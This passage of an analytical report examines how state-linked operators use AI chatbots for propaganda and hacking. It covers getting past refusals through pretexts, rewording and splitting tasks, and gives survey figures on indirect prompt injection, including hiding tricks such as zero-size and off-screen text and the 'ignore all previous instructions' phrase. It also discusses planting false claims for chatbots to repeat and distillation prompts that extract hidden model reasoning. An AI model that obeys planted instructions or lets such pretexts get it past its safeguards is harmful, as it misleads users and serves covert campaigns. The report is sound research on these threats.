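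The operator had Claude score the station's journalists on criteria that included political loyalty and recommend which ones to dismiss. When Claude objected to the political criteria, the operator gave them neutral names and continued. But Claude refused to name real people as militants, a request that Anthropic believes was meant to get the security forces to act against them. The operator used claims from anonymous sources instead, so the story no longer pointed to particular people, though it may still have been false.

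In another case connected to Russian state media, Claude marked some claims as unverified. The user told it to drop the warnings and present everything as confirmed. The warnings were only advice, so this direct instruction was enough to remove them without a jailbreak.

Rewording does occur, including in at least one operation tied to a state. It matters less for propaganda than it would for a forbidden subject, because a jailbreak helps only with requests that the model refuses. If a model refused only 5% of a propagandist's requests, for example, even a perfect jailbreak would raise the share that succeed only from 95% to 100%. These figures are hypothetical, since neither company publishes a refusal rate for influence operations.

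The missing 5% may still matter to the person it concerns. Most of the refusals involved harm to particular people, such as Takaichi, Li Ying or the people in Bangui whom the operator wanted to call militants. The models were inconsistent, since the Iranian accounts and the Emirati user both got files on named people. But a refusal can protect someone from a false accusation even if it does nothing to stop the wider campaign.

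### Why hackers use pretexts

False pretexts are better documented in hacking than in propaganda. One example is the user who posed as a contestant to get help from Gemini, though Joyce does not tie that user to any state. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a hacking campaign that it called GTG-1002 and suspected China of sponsoring. The operators used role-play, telling Claude that they worked for a legitimate security company and were running defensive tests.

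The difference comes from the requests themselves. A request to break into a particular server looks dangerous whoever sends it, but security professionals make such requests every day with the owner's permission. A model can't check whether the owner has agreed, so the obvious lie for a hacker is to claim permission. A propagandist can ask for an article to be translated without explaining why.

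Hackers can also avoid a refusal by dividing the work. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* describes Russian-language users who asked ChatGPT for malware and, when it refused, requested the code piece by piece. The article doesn't tie them to a state. Once divided, the task resembles influence work, because each piece looks like ordinary programming and the harm appears only when someone assembles them.

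Hackers and propagandists may differ less than these examples suggest. Anthropic also describes a Russian espionage group that used Claude in attacks on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's AI agents rewrote its malware whenever security software detected it. Anthropic doesn't mention a pretext. Perhaps the group didn't need one, or Anthropic left it out so others wouldn't copy it.

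A Chinese surveillance case falls between the two kinds of work. The user was trying to recruit informants close to Uyghur fighters in Syria. Anthropic believes, with low confidence, that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security. Claude translated messages and drafted approaches in the local dialect, but it declined several requests for covert interrogation and for large numbers of fake personas. The user also had Claude play an Arabic-speaking expert who checked the messages for mistakes. This role improved the work, but nothing in the account suggests that it got Claude to do anything it had refused.

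### What determined an operation's reach

Both companies rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six, and the ratings below are their own. Category one means the content stayed within a single community on one platform, and category four means it reached mainstream media.

| Operation | Link to a state | Refusal described? | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign against Takaichi | User associated with Chinese law enforcement | Yes, of the plan | Not rated; almost no engagement |
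| US data centres | Company probably serving Chinese provincial governments | Yes, of attacks on a dissident | 1 |
| Malaysian election platform | Unproven; commercial firm in Istanbul | Yes, several | 2 |
| MEK network | None; opposition group | No | 2 |
| Three Iranian propaganda bodies | Named state institutions | No | 3 |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | UAE officials, with high confidence | No | 3 |
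| Central African radio station | Politology, under Russian intelligence | Yes, of naming "militants" | 4 |
| Iranian fake journalists | Unproven; apparently for hire | None in press accounts | 4 |
| Russian front in Latin America | Russian, no agency named | None in press accounts | 5 |
| Russian state media | Staff and contractors of state outlets | No | Not rated; some material aired |

The table shows no sign that getting more out of a model led to more reach. The operators with the widest reach used ChatGPT mainly for internal reports, and an official-looking email helped them more than generated comments did. They said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event. According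 to NPR, a Polish news story about it then prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest banning Bandera's admirers from entry.

Access to an existing audience also mattered. One user linked to Rybar, a large pro-Russian network on Telegram and X, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them online. The most popular, posted by an account with more than 600,000 followers, had over 150,000 views, while another, posted by an account with 827 followers, had 57. Since both tweets came from the same prompt, the writing is very unlikely to explain the difference.

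The Iranian journalists are the best evidence that a model can help. They placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, although few got much reaction from readers. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI gave the operation language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar Iranian effort would have struggled more with this a few years ago. ChatGPT writes fluent English for anyone who asks, without a jailbreak.

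Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, found that AI had increased the speed and scale at which influence campaigns produce material (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy 2025, *Cheap Tricks*). It is still unclear whether these campaigns change public opinion (DiResta 2026, *Production, Persuasion, and Power*).

Reach is also a poor measure of harm when a campaign targets one person, because it can succeed even if nobody else sees it. According to the Chinese user's reports, some dissidents had posted less, or given up entirely, after sustained harassment. OpenAI could not verify most of these claims but thought they should be taken seriously.

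### How reliable are the developers' reports?

OpenAI and Anthropic can read what an operator typed into their models, which almost nobody else can, and they can see an operation while the operator is still preparing it. However, Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot follow the material once it is published, and neither company sees what the operator does with other models. An operator who appears never to have used a jailbreak on ChatGPT may therefore have used one elsewhere. The "Godsin" user, for example, had ChatGPT write image prompts for Gemini. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) links a group that OpenAI had banned the year before to an operation that Anthropic exposed.

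Much of the evidence is what operators told the model about their own work, often in reports meant to impress a superior or a client. The Russians in Latin America took credit for events they had not caused. The Malaysian platform's dashboard showed millions of views that Anthropic could not verify. Such documents are better evidence of an operation's aims than of its results.

The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel examples it has found, not typical misuse. Nine influence operations in one report are enough to establish that a practice occurs, but not how often. Neither company publishes how many operations it found or what share involved a refusal or a jailbreak.

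Uneven detection could further skew the published cases. Suppose that half of all operations use jailbreaks, and that a developer catches 40% of the operations that don't but only 10% of those that do, because a pretext good enough to get past the model's refusals also gets past the monitoring. Jailbreaks would then appear in only 20% of the cases caught. The bias could also run the other way, since repeated attempts to get past a refusal may draw an investigator's attention. Without knowing which effect is larger, nobody can reliably estimate from the published cases how often operations use jailbreaks.

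Both companies have commercial reasons to publish. Reports of banned accounts advertise their safeguards, and Anthropic takes care to mention that, apart from one case of illicit copying, none of the misuse involved its most advanced models. OpenAI had an especially direct interest in June 2026, when it reported on a foreign campaign against new data centres, which it depends on. It also described a related network that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. Readers could easily conclude that China manufactured the opposition to data centres. However, OpenAI called the debate legitimate and reported that the campaign had almost no effect, which suggests it was not trying to exaggerate the threat.

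The least flattering parts of the companies' reports deserve the most trust, because a company gains little by admitting that its model wrote manuals for Iranian propagandists without refusing. Reports of refusals need more caution because they make the product look good and outsiders can't check them.

Anthropic is inconsistent about whether ghost-written testimony was delivered. In its overview of trends, it lists testimony that someone delivered in a live session of the UN Human Rights Council, but in its account of the Emirati case, it says it cannot confirm whether any of the testimony reached its intended audience. The overview may rely on evidence that the case study leaves out, but the two passages give different impressions of what the operation achieved.

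Outside evidence confirms that several of the operations were real. The Bolivian government denied a claim made in a fake audio clip that the Russians had spread, and the Middle East Monitor took down its fake authors' pages. Independent researchers can also study propaganda directly. In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues studied a Russia-linked site that had started using AI. But because such research starts from what an operation published, it can't establish what the operators typed or whether a model refused. The claim that they needed no jailbreak therefore rests almost entirely on the companies' word.

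Chinese and Russian models hardly appear in this record, although state propagandists may use them for much of their work. The best glimpse comes from leaked documents of GoLaxy, a Chinese company that seems to be using generative AI for influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). An opinion article in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) links GoLaxy's public platform to DeepSeek-R1. R1 gives Beijing's position on Taiwan by default, and GoLaxy could retrain its own copy to remove unwanted refusals without a foreign developer seeing any of it.

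## Can planted text turn a chatbot against its own users?

Planted text can make a chatbot mislead the person using it, though probably less often than the most quoted figures suggest. An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page for the model to obey, or publish a false claim for the model to find and repeat. Thousands of pages already contain hidden instructions, but the main published surveys don't link any political ones to a state. False claims have a much clearer link to governments, and chatbots have repeated Russian claims in particular, mostly when users asked about topics that reliable outlets hadn't covered.

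### One page, two attacks

Suppose a fire breaks out at a port, and a user asks an AI assistant what caused it. The assistant searches the web and opens a news page that an attacker controls. The attacker could leave the visible article accurate but add a line in white text on a white background, telling any AI model that reads the page to blame a neighbouring country. Or the attacker could openly claim in the article that the neighbour's drone started the fire.

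| Stage | Hidden instruction | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The assistant has to open the page | The assistant has to open the page |
| Reading | Software strips the formatting, so the hidden line looks like any other text | The model reads the article as a report about the fire |
| Answering | The model obeys the line instead of just answering the user | The model does what the user asked but relies on a bad source |
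| What the user sees by clicking the link | An article that doesn't support the answer | An article that agrees with the answer |
| Possible remedy | Keep the model from obeying text it retrieves | Find better sources, or check who is making the claim |

A careful user who checks the source may catch the hidden instruction, but the same check makes the false claim look more credible.

### What people use hidden instructions for

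Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, mostly from a public archive called Common Crawl, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections. Many of the 31,206 matches came from tutorials and articles about the subject. The team checked them all and confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. In the Common Crawl data, about one page in 120,000 contained an injection.

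| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it write nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
| Exposing AI bots | 3,096 |
| Changing the model's task for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Some injections had more than one purpose, so the figures add up to more than the total. The most common injection was a request for random numbers. Most injections seem to come from website owners who are annoyed by AI crawlers or want better publicity. About 80% were in the site's own content rather than in comments or third-party listings, and about 87% were invisible to human visitors.

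Google ran a similar search on several editions of the same archive and found a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the number of cases, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Most of what it found was pranks, search promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. The few attempts to steal data or delete files were crude.

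Some criminals have put more effort into planting text. In December 2025, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, Unit 42, found a scam advertisement for "military glasses" that contained 24 hidden attempts to get an AI ad checker to approve it. The scammers shrank the text to zero size, moved it off the screen and had the browser assemble some of it after the page loaded. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a working ad checker. Researchers at another security firm, Forcepoint, found a page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, aimed at AI agents that can spend money, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

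### How often models obey

Khodayari's team tested 100 different injections from their collection by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models obeyed the injection in 81 trials, or 1.6%.

| Models | Trials | Obeyed | Recognised an injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 1,200 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
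| Medium open models | 2,000 | 0.6% | 20.7% |
| Large open models | 1,200 | 1.2% | 13.8% |
| Closed models | 800 | 0.6% | 25.1% |

When software reduced the page to plain text, the models obeyed the hidden line 3.9% of the time, and the small models 8%. With the page's code left in, the rate fell to 1.1%, probably because the code showed that someone had hidden the line. Errors account for part of that drop, since the longer format was too much for some models and a fifth of those trials ended in an error. In six trials, a model warned about the injection and then obeyed it.

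These rates describe the injections that people have put on websites, most of them simple and many of them jokes. An attacker who first tests an injection against a particular assistant should do far better, as the adaptive attacks that Ye and colleagues cite show. The average may also hide large differences between injections. One that works on a popular assistant may work for a large share of the users whose assistants read that page, while a hundred others never work.

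### No state has been caught planting a political one

None of the purposes in Khodayari's survey is political. Google and Unit 42 don't attribute any of the injections they describe to a government. According to Help Net Security, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint did notice the same templates on several domains, which suggests that some attackers share tools. A state could plant a political injection, but these sources don't document a case.

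Wording that might be used in such an attack already exists. Khodayari's team found instructions on 540 pages of a single website for AI systems to treat the page as the authoritative source on its subject and distrust all others. The team classed this as promotion, but a government's news site could carry nearly the same text.

The surveys could easily have missed a state operation. They looked for known phrases, mostly in English, and their main archive leaves out most social media. An injection emailed to a foreign ministry would not appear in a crawl of the public web. Khodayari and colleagues treat their total as a lower bound.

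States may also prefer planting false claims to planting hidden commands. A hidden command on a news site has no innocent explanation, so it is embarrassing once somebody finds it. A false article can pass for bad journalism, and it can also mislead human readers and distort ordinary search results.

### Russia's Pravda network

The Pravda network (*pravda* is Russian for "truth") is the case that has worried researchers most. Its websites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reported 150 domains and about 3.6 million articles. In March 2026, Joseph Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, put the total at seven million articles. He was speaking at an event recorded in *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026), published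 by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank.

The sites also reach models indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Pravda links on Wikipedia, which AI developers use heavily for training, and in the notes that X users add to correct misleading posts. A model trained to discount Pravda domains may still rely on a Wikipedia article that cites one.

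Bodnar thinks the Pravda network looks deliberately set up to influence language models, a tactic known as "LLM grooming". He cited John Mark Dougan, a former Florida policeman in Russia who runs hundreds of fake news sites, as evidence that Russia has such a strategy. Dougan had complained that AI models were biased towards the West and needed training from the Russian perspective. But he was talking about the models that write articles for his sites, so the remark is weak evidence about the Pravda network or foreign chatbots. Bodnar also said that, as far as he knew, none of Dougan's sites had turned up in a chatbot's answer, which suggests that publishing a huge amount of text is not enough to influence chatbots.

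### Why the audits disagree

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33.5% of answers and debunked them in 48.2%. The rest were inconclusive. The one-in-three figure spread widely, often as though it described ordinary use.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* reached a very different result a month later. The researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland, asking each one four times per chatbot and country. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), nearly all from Copilot, and most of those answers cast doubt on the claim or called the reports conflicting.

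The researchers blame the Pravda links on "data voids", subjects that reliable sources hardly cover. Five of their questions came from NewsGuard, and 14 of the answers to these linked to Pravda. Another five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, such as those about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia, and produced the other 20 answers with Pravda links. The remaining three were about well-known claims that major outlets had already debunked, and none of the 96 answers to these linked to Pravda. The researchers also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions and not publishing the full set.

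Data voids and planting are compatible explanations, because an invented event is always a data void. Reliable outlets don't report on something that never happened, so the only pages about it may be the planted ones. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested this by asking Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites were promoting and mainstream outlets had ignored. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral in 71%.

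One question was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which according to GDI it had not. Mistral said in one answer, "Yes, as of August 2026, Russia has taken control of the village". Claude quoted the Russian defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. Both count towards the 70% or so of answers that repeated the claim, although Claude's would have served a reader fairly well. By GDI's count, Mistral stated the claim as fact in 48% of those answers and Claude in 28%. That is about a third of all Mistral's answers and a fifth of Claude's, on questions that GDI chose because they were likely to cause trouble.

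Chatbots do better on current news in general. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test in which NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots about 15 recent falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran. Each chatbot got two questions per falsehood, one neutral and one that assumed the falsehood was true. The chatbots clearly debunked about three-quarters of the falsehoods. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six corrected the question. The chatbots left falsehoods unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, but the AI summaries above search results did worse than both.

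| Test | Questions about | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Pravda network claims | Repeated the claim | 33.5% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | Obscure and well-known Pravda claims | Supported the claim | 5% |
| NPR | Recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods | Did not clearly debunk it | About 25% |
| GDI | Claims that mainstream outlets ignored | Repeated it, even with a warning | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |
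| GDI | The same claims | Presented it as true | About 20% (Claude), 34% (Mistral) |

All of these tests started from known falsehoods, so none measures how often ordinary users encounter one. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, came closer to measuring this by using software to generate questions from both documented propaganda and news items. Across five models, they found much less Kremlin-aligned content than the small audits had suggested, and it was especially rare when questions resembled ordinary searches about Ukraine.

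China also seems to have planted claims. In one false story, millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te. In NewsGuard's tests, Copilot supported the story with an article from AmigoNews.net, one of a network of fake news sites reportedly controlled by the Chinese government. ChatGPT did better in NPR's experiment, pointing out that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts.

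Blocking known propaganda sites may do little to stop a chatbot from agreeing with false claims. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, and the number of answers whose search results included any of them fell from 30 out of 34 to one. But Claude agreed with the false claim in 13 answers with the list and 10 without it, a difference too small to be meaningful. The claims had presumably spread to sites that were not on the list.

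### State media in plain sight

Covert networks supply only a small part of the material from hostile states that chatbots cite. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), from a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants to questions about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states appeared in 34.6% of the answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The covert Pravda network made up 1% of these citations, and most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions.

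A campaign aimed at the vote would probably have raised the share as the election approached, but the share did not rise. Answers in Russian about Sweden's election had a similar problem, with a share of 20.9%. The researchers therefore mainly blame how the assistants find sources in Russian. They judged the answers generally factual, but the assistants rarely told users that a source belonged to a state, and a Russian-speaking Latvian voter saw such sources almost nine times as often as a Latvian-speaking one.

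*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an earlier ISD investigation, also tested chatbots in several languages. Russian state-linked sources appeared in 18% of answers about the war in Ukraine, according to the news site The Insider. The share was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for manipulative ones. Bodnar said that language made no statistical difference in ISD's tests, unlike in the Latvian study. The two studies asked about different subjects, and the Latvian gap was specific to Russian, so language may matter mainly where a state's own media dominate the available text.

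The highest figure comes from FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), which found state-aligned media in 57% of answers about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine and the tensions over Taiwan. FDD asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions, each ending with a request for sources. Much of the result depends on Qatar's Al Jazeera, which appeared in answers to 52% of the questions. FDD counts it as state-aligned because Qatar's government mostly funds it and the country has little press freedom. Readers who consider Al Jazeera a normal news organisation will find the 57% figure far less alarming. It is harder to dismiss the narrower finding that Pravda or TASS, the Russian state news agency, appeared in answers to 20% of neutral questions about Ukraine.

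FDD's explanation is that many Western newspapers charge for access or block AI crawlers, while state media are free and welcome them. It cites a study in which 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving their articles. A newspaper that blocks these systems to protect its income can make chatbots more likely to draw on TASS, even if nobody in Moscow plants any text.

It is less clear that chatbots are worse than search engines in this respect. FDD gives examples of propaganda sites that a chatbot cited but that didn't appear in the first 100 Google results. NPR compared the two more systematically and found that AI answers and search links mostly led to state media at similar rates. A chatbot can also cite a source without accepting its claims, though the sources seem to have some influence. In NPR's test, Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in the answers where it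 failed to debunk a falsehood.

### State media in the training data

A state's media can also influence a model through its training data. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues, compared CulturaX, a public collection of training text, with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million of the Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%, matched. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

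The researchers then trained Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, further on such news. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese to questions about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of cases. If the training had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%. The effect carried over into other languages, most strongly into those with similar writing systems.

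Commercial models show signs of the same influence. In a blind comparison, nine people rated a model's Chinese answer as more favourable to China's institutions and leaders than its English answer in 75.3% of cases. Across 37 countries, models also gave more favourable answers about governments in the local language where the press was less free. The 37-country result is only a correlation, and the extra training on Llama 2 was far more concentrated than anything a state could expect from text scattered across the web. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, reports that the pattern also holds in the current generation of models.

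Most of this influence is probably a side effect of censorship. Chinese state media were writing for Chinese readers long before chatbots existed, and still do. A government that controls its country's press gets some influence over foreign models without intending to, and the researchers worry that governments will now have a reason to seek that influence deliberately.

### Governments as customers

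At least one government has paid for this kind of influence. In September 2025, the American company Clock Tower X registered with the US Justice Department as a foreign agent working for Israel. Its filing described a $6 million contract that included creating websites and other content to affect how GPT models frame their answers. The filing shows what the company promised to do, but it is not evidence that any chatbot's answers changed.

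The contract is unusual in being public, but the service is common. Companies already pay to have chatbots mention their products, which is known as generative engine optimisation. Miller, in *AI Manipulation*, counts more than 50 firms in the business and puts the market at $1.01 billion in 2025. A ministry that publishes accurate pages in a form that chatbots can easily read is doing ordinary public relations. Planting content this way becomes deceptive when the ministry hides who wrote the pages or invents what they report.

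### Turning the trick on propaganda bots

Members of the public have also used injections against suspected propagandists. In mid-2024, users of X began replying to argumentative political accounts with an order to ignore all previous instructions and do something silly. If an account's software passes replies to a language model, the model may follow the order. This is an indirect prompt injection against whoever runs the account.

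In a well-known exchange from July 2024, a user told an account that had been criticising Joe Biden to write a poem about tangerines, and the account posted one. The reply suggests that a model was writing the account's posts, but it doesn't show who ran the account. The operator could have been a foreign agency, an American campaigner, a spammer or a person playing along.

A more dramatic post from June 2024 was almost certainly fake. An account seemed to malfunction and publish its instructions, written in Russian, to argue in support of Donald Trump, along with an error message about expired ChatGPT credits. But the supposed computer code was malformed, the Russian was awkward, and the model's name was wrong. After "ignore all previous instructions" became a popular joke, many real people also answered it with poems and recipes, so obeying it became weaker evidence that an account was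 a bot.

An account's failure to obey a planted command is also weak evidence that a person wrote its comments. In many of the operations that OpenAI and Anthropic have described, staff had a chatbot write comments and then posted them through fake accounts. A command sent in reply to such a comment reaches a person, who can ignore it. The trick therefore catches only the most automated and careless operators, and none of these exchanges alone was enough to identify a state behind the account.

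### What a successful hijack could achieve

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) suggests that even if an attacker got a popular chatbot to argue a foreign government's case, users' opinions would not change much. In the experiment, which involved 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

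Open argument persuades people, but a chatbot that suddenly started campaigning for a foreign government would alarm its users and its developer. Covert argument is harder to notice but achieves very little. The researchers also controlled the chatbot for the full eight weeks, whereas a hidden instruction normally works only when the assistant reads the page containing it. Even if an attacker had that control for 1% of a country's chatbot users, a 1-point effect on them would shift average opinion among all users by 0.01 points.

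The experiment tested arguments about a policy on which people already had opinions. A false report about an unfamiliar event may work differently, because the reader has no view to defend and no reason to doubt a direct answer. Someone who asks Mistral about Volnoye and reads "Yes" may believe it. None of the audits checked whether users believed the answers they got, or still believed them a week later.

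A hijacked assistant may be more valuable for stealing data than for persuasion. Forcepoint's researchers point out that an assistant that can only summarise pages is a low risk, while one that can send emails, run commands or make payments is a much better target. An intelligence service would gain more from one assistant that forwards a diplomat's files than from thousands of slanted summaries. Khodayari's team found only 13 injections meant to steal data, but a spy would have little reason to leave one on a public website when they could email it directly to the diplomat.

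## Is copying a rival's model through prompts part of the contest?

Copying through prompts has become a dispute between the American and Chinese governments, although the published evidence suggests that companies are doing the copying. American developers accuse Chinese labs of using fake accounts to send millions of prompts to American models and training their own models on the answers. Some of this distillation is hostile prompting, because the prompts were written to extract reasoning that the developer withholds. In the case closest to censorship, DeepSeek reportedly had Claude write material on dissidents and party leaders that would be safe under Chinese rules, which probably didn't require tricking the model.

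### When copying becomes a jailbreak

Most distillation uses ordinary prompts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Such a prompt looks suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so labs there go through resellers that create accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' prompts with other customers' requests. This is fraud, but it isn't hostile prompting by itself because, like the propagandists' VPNs, it doesn't change the model's input.

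A prompt that gets a model to reveal its hidden reasoning is a jailbreak, because it defeats a restriction. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but their developers show users only a summary. The full text is valuable to a copier because it records the steps that led to the answer. For example, the answer to a programming problem might be one corrected line, while the reasoning shows how the model found the mistake.

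Some labs told Claude to write out its reasoning, and others disguised the request as a different task, such as translation. According to Anthropic, one lab tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Nearly all failed, but the lab used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a similar campaign of over 100,000 prompts against Gemini. Google says its systems detected the attack in real time and protected the reasoning.

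### Two accounts from Anthropic

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, it described further campaigns by seven Chinese labs, including these three.

| Lab | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
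| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| SenseTime | None | No figure |

Alibaba's campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Each request included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning, and Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to train three versions of Qwen. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba switched to another group.

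The figures don't count new training examples. Z.ai used Claude largely to clean up text it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, so people who thought they were using Kimi or DeepSeek got Claude's answers. The labs saved at least some of those answers for training. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, which requires no prompting.

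### Answers that are safe under censorship

Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek also had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive queries", such as questions about dissidents, party leaders or authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks this was "likely" meant to train DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from censored topics. It traced the Claude accounts used to specific researchers at the lab.

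A Chinese developer has a clear use for such material, because the Chinese standards don't let a model refuse every political question. The developer needs fluent example answers for training that avoid forbidden content, and a model can write thousands of them far faster than employees can.

Suppose a user asks why a certain dissident is in prison. A frank answer would describe the charges and the criticism of the trial. A safe one might say that Chinese courts decide cases according to law, and then offer to explain how the courts work. The developer pairs the question x with the safe answer, whose tokens are y₁, …, y_T, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce

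L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

L gets smaller as the model gives the safe answer a higher probability. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so the other answers, including the frank one, become less likely overall. After enough varied examples, the model also tends to give safe answers to similar questions, including questions about people who never appeared in the training data, so nobody has to give it a list of banned subjects.

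This may not take many examples. In the experiment by Naseh and colleagues, 30 censored answers about Taiwan were enough to make a small model censor that subject and others. Safe answers written by Claude could spread in the same way, making a model deflect questions rather than refuse them.

Anthropic also reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards in training. Anthropic lists this grading separately and doesn't connect it with politics, but if the criteria had included avoiding censored subjects, the training would have rewarded evasive answers.

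The evidence for all this is one short, ambiguous passage. "Alternatives to queries" could mean safe answers to sensitive questions or harmless questions to replace them. Safe answers fit Anthropic's guess about the purpose better. But DeepSeek could have used harmless questions to clean a training set, or paired them with sensitive ones to train a filter for its service. Either use would help with censorship without teaching the model to deflect.

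Anthropic didn't publish any of the political prompts or Claude's replies, and it doesn't say how many there were or whether DeepSeek trained a released model on them. It also doesn't say whether the exchanges came before or after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, when DeepSeek could already produce censored answers. Its September account of DeepSeek doesn't mention political answers. Anthropic's statement that DeepSeek asked for this material is credible because Anthropic can read what its customers type. Its explanation of why DeepSeek wanted the material is plausible, but there is no public evidence that Claude's text changed what DeepSeek's users read.

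Anthropic could make the claim easier to test by publishing a sample. Researchers could then check whether deflections from DeepSeek's later models resemble Claude's text more closely than those from DeepSeek's earlier models.

Nothing suggests that Claude refused these requests. Press officers and diplomats often want tactful answers to awkward questions, so a model has little reason to refuse to write one. This part of the campaign was therefore probably not a jailbreak, even though the accounts were fraudulent. Its purpose was also almost the opposite of that of the activists who jailbroke Chinese chatbots, since it used an American model to help a Chinese company satisfy Chinese censors.

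### Do 150,000 exchanges matter?

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open American model Olmo 3, thinks DeepSeek's share of the February total was so small that its effect on the company's next model would be negligible. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he writes that 150,000 samples are "only scratching the surface" of a serious experiment, and that the work was probably done by a small team that most of DeepSeek didn't know about.

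Lambert takes the other two campaigns more seriously. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in one of Olmo 3's training sets. Even so, Lambert doubts that distillation was crucial. Training a model on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes it worse. The best models also need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by having its own attempts scored, and another model's answers can't replace those attempts.

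DeepSeek's use of Claude has grown since Lambert wrote. Anthropic counted 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks of July, about 80 times the February figure. The July total may include forwarded customer requests that DeepSeek never used for training, but it is much harder to dismiss as a small experiment.

Lambert's argument is also weaker for censorship than for general ability, because a collection too small to improve a model's programming ability could still change how it talks about dissidents. If only one in a thousand of the original 150,000 exchanges had been political, DeepSeek would have had 150 examples, five times as many as Naseh's team used. That proportion is invented, and a large model might need more examples than a small one.

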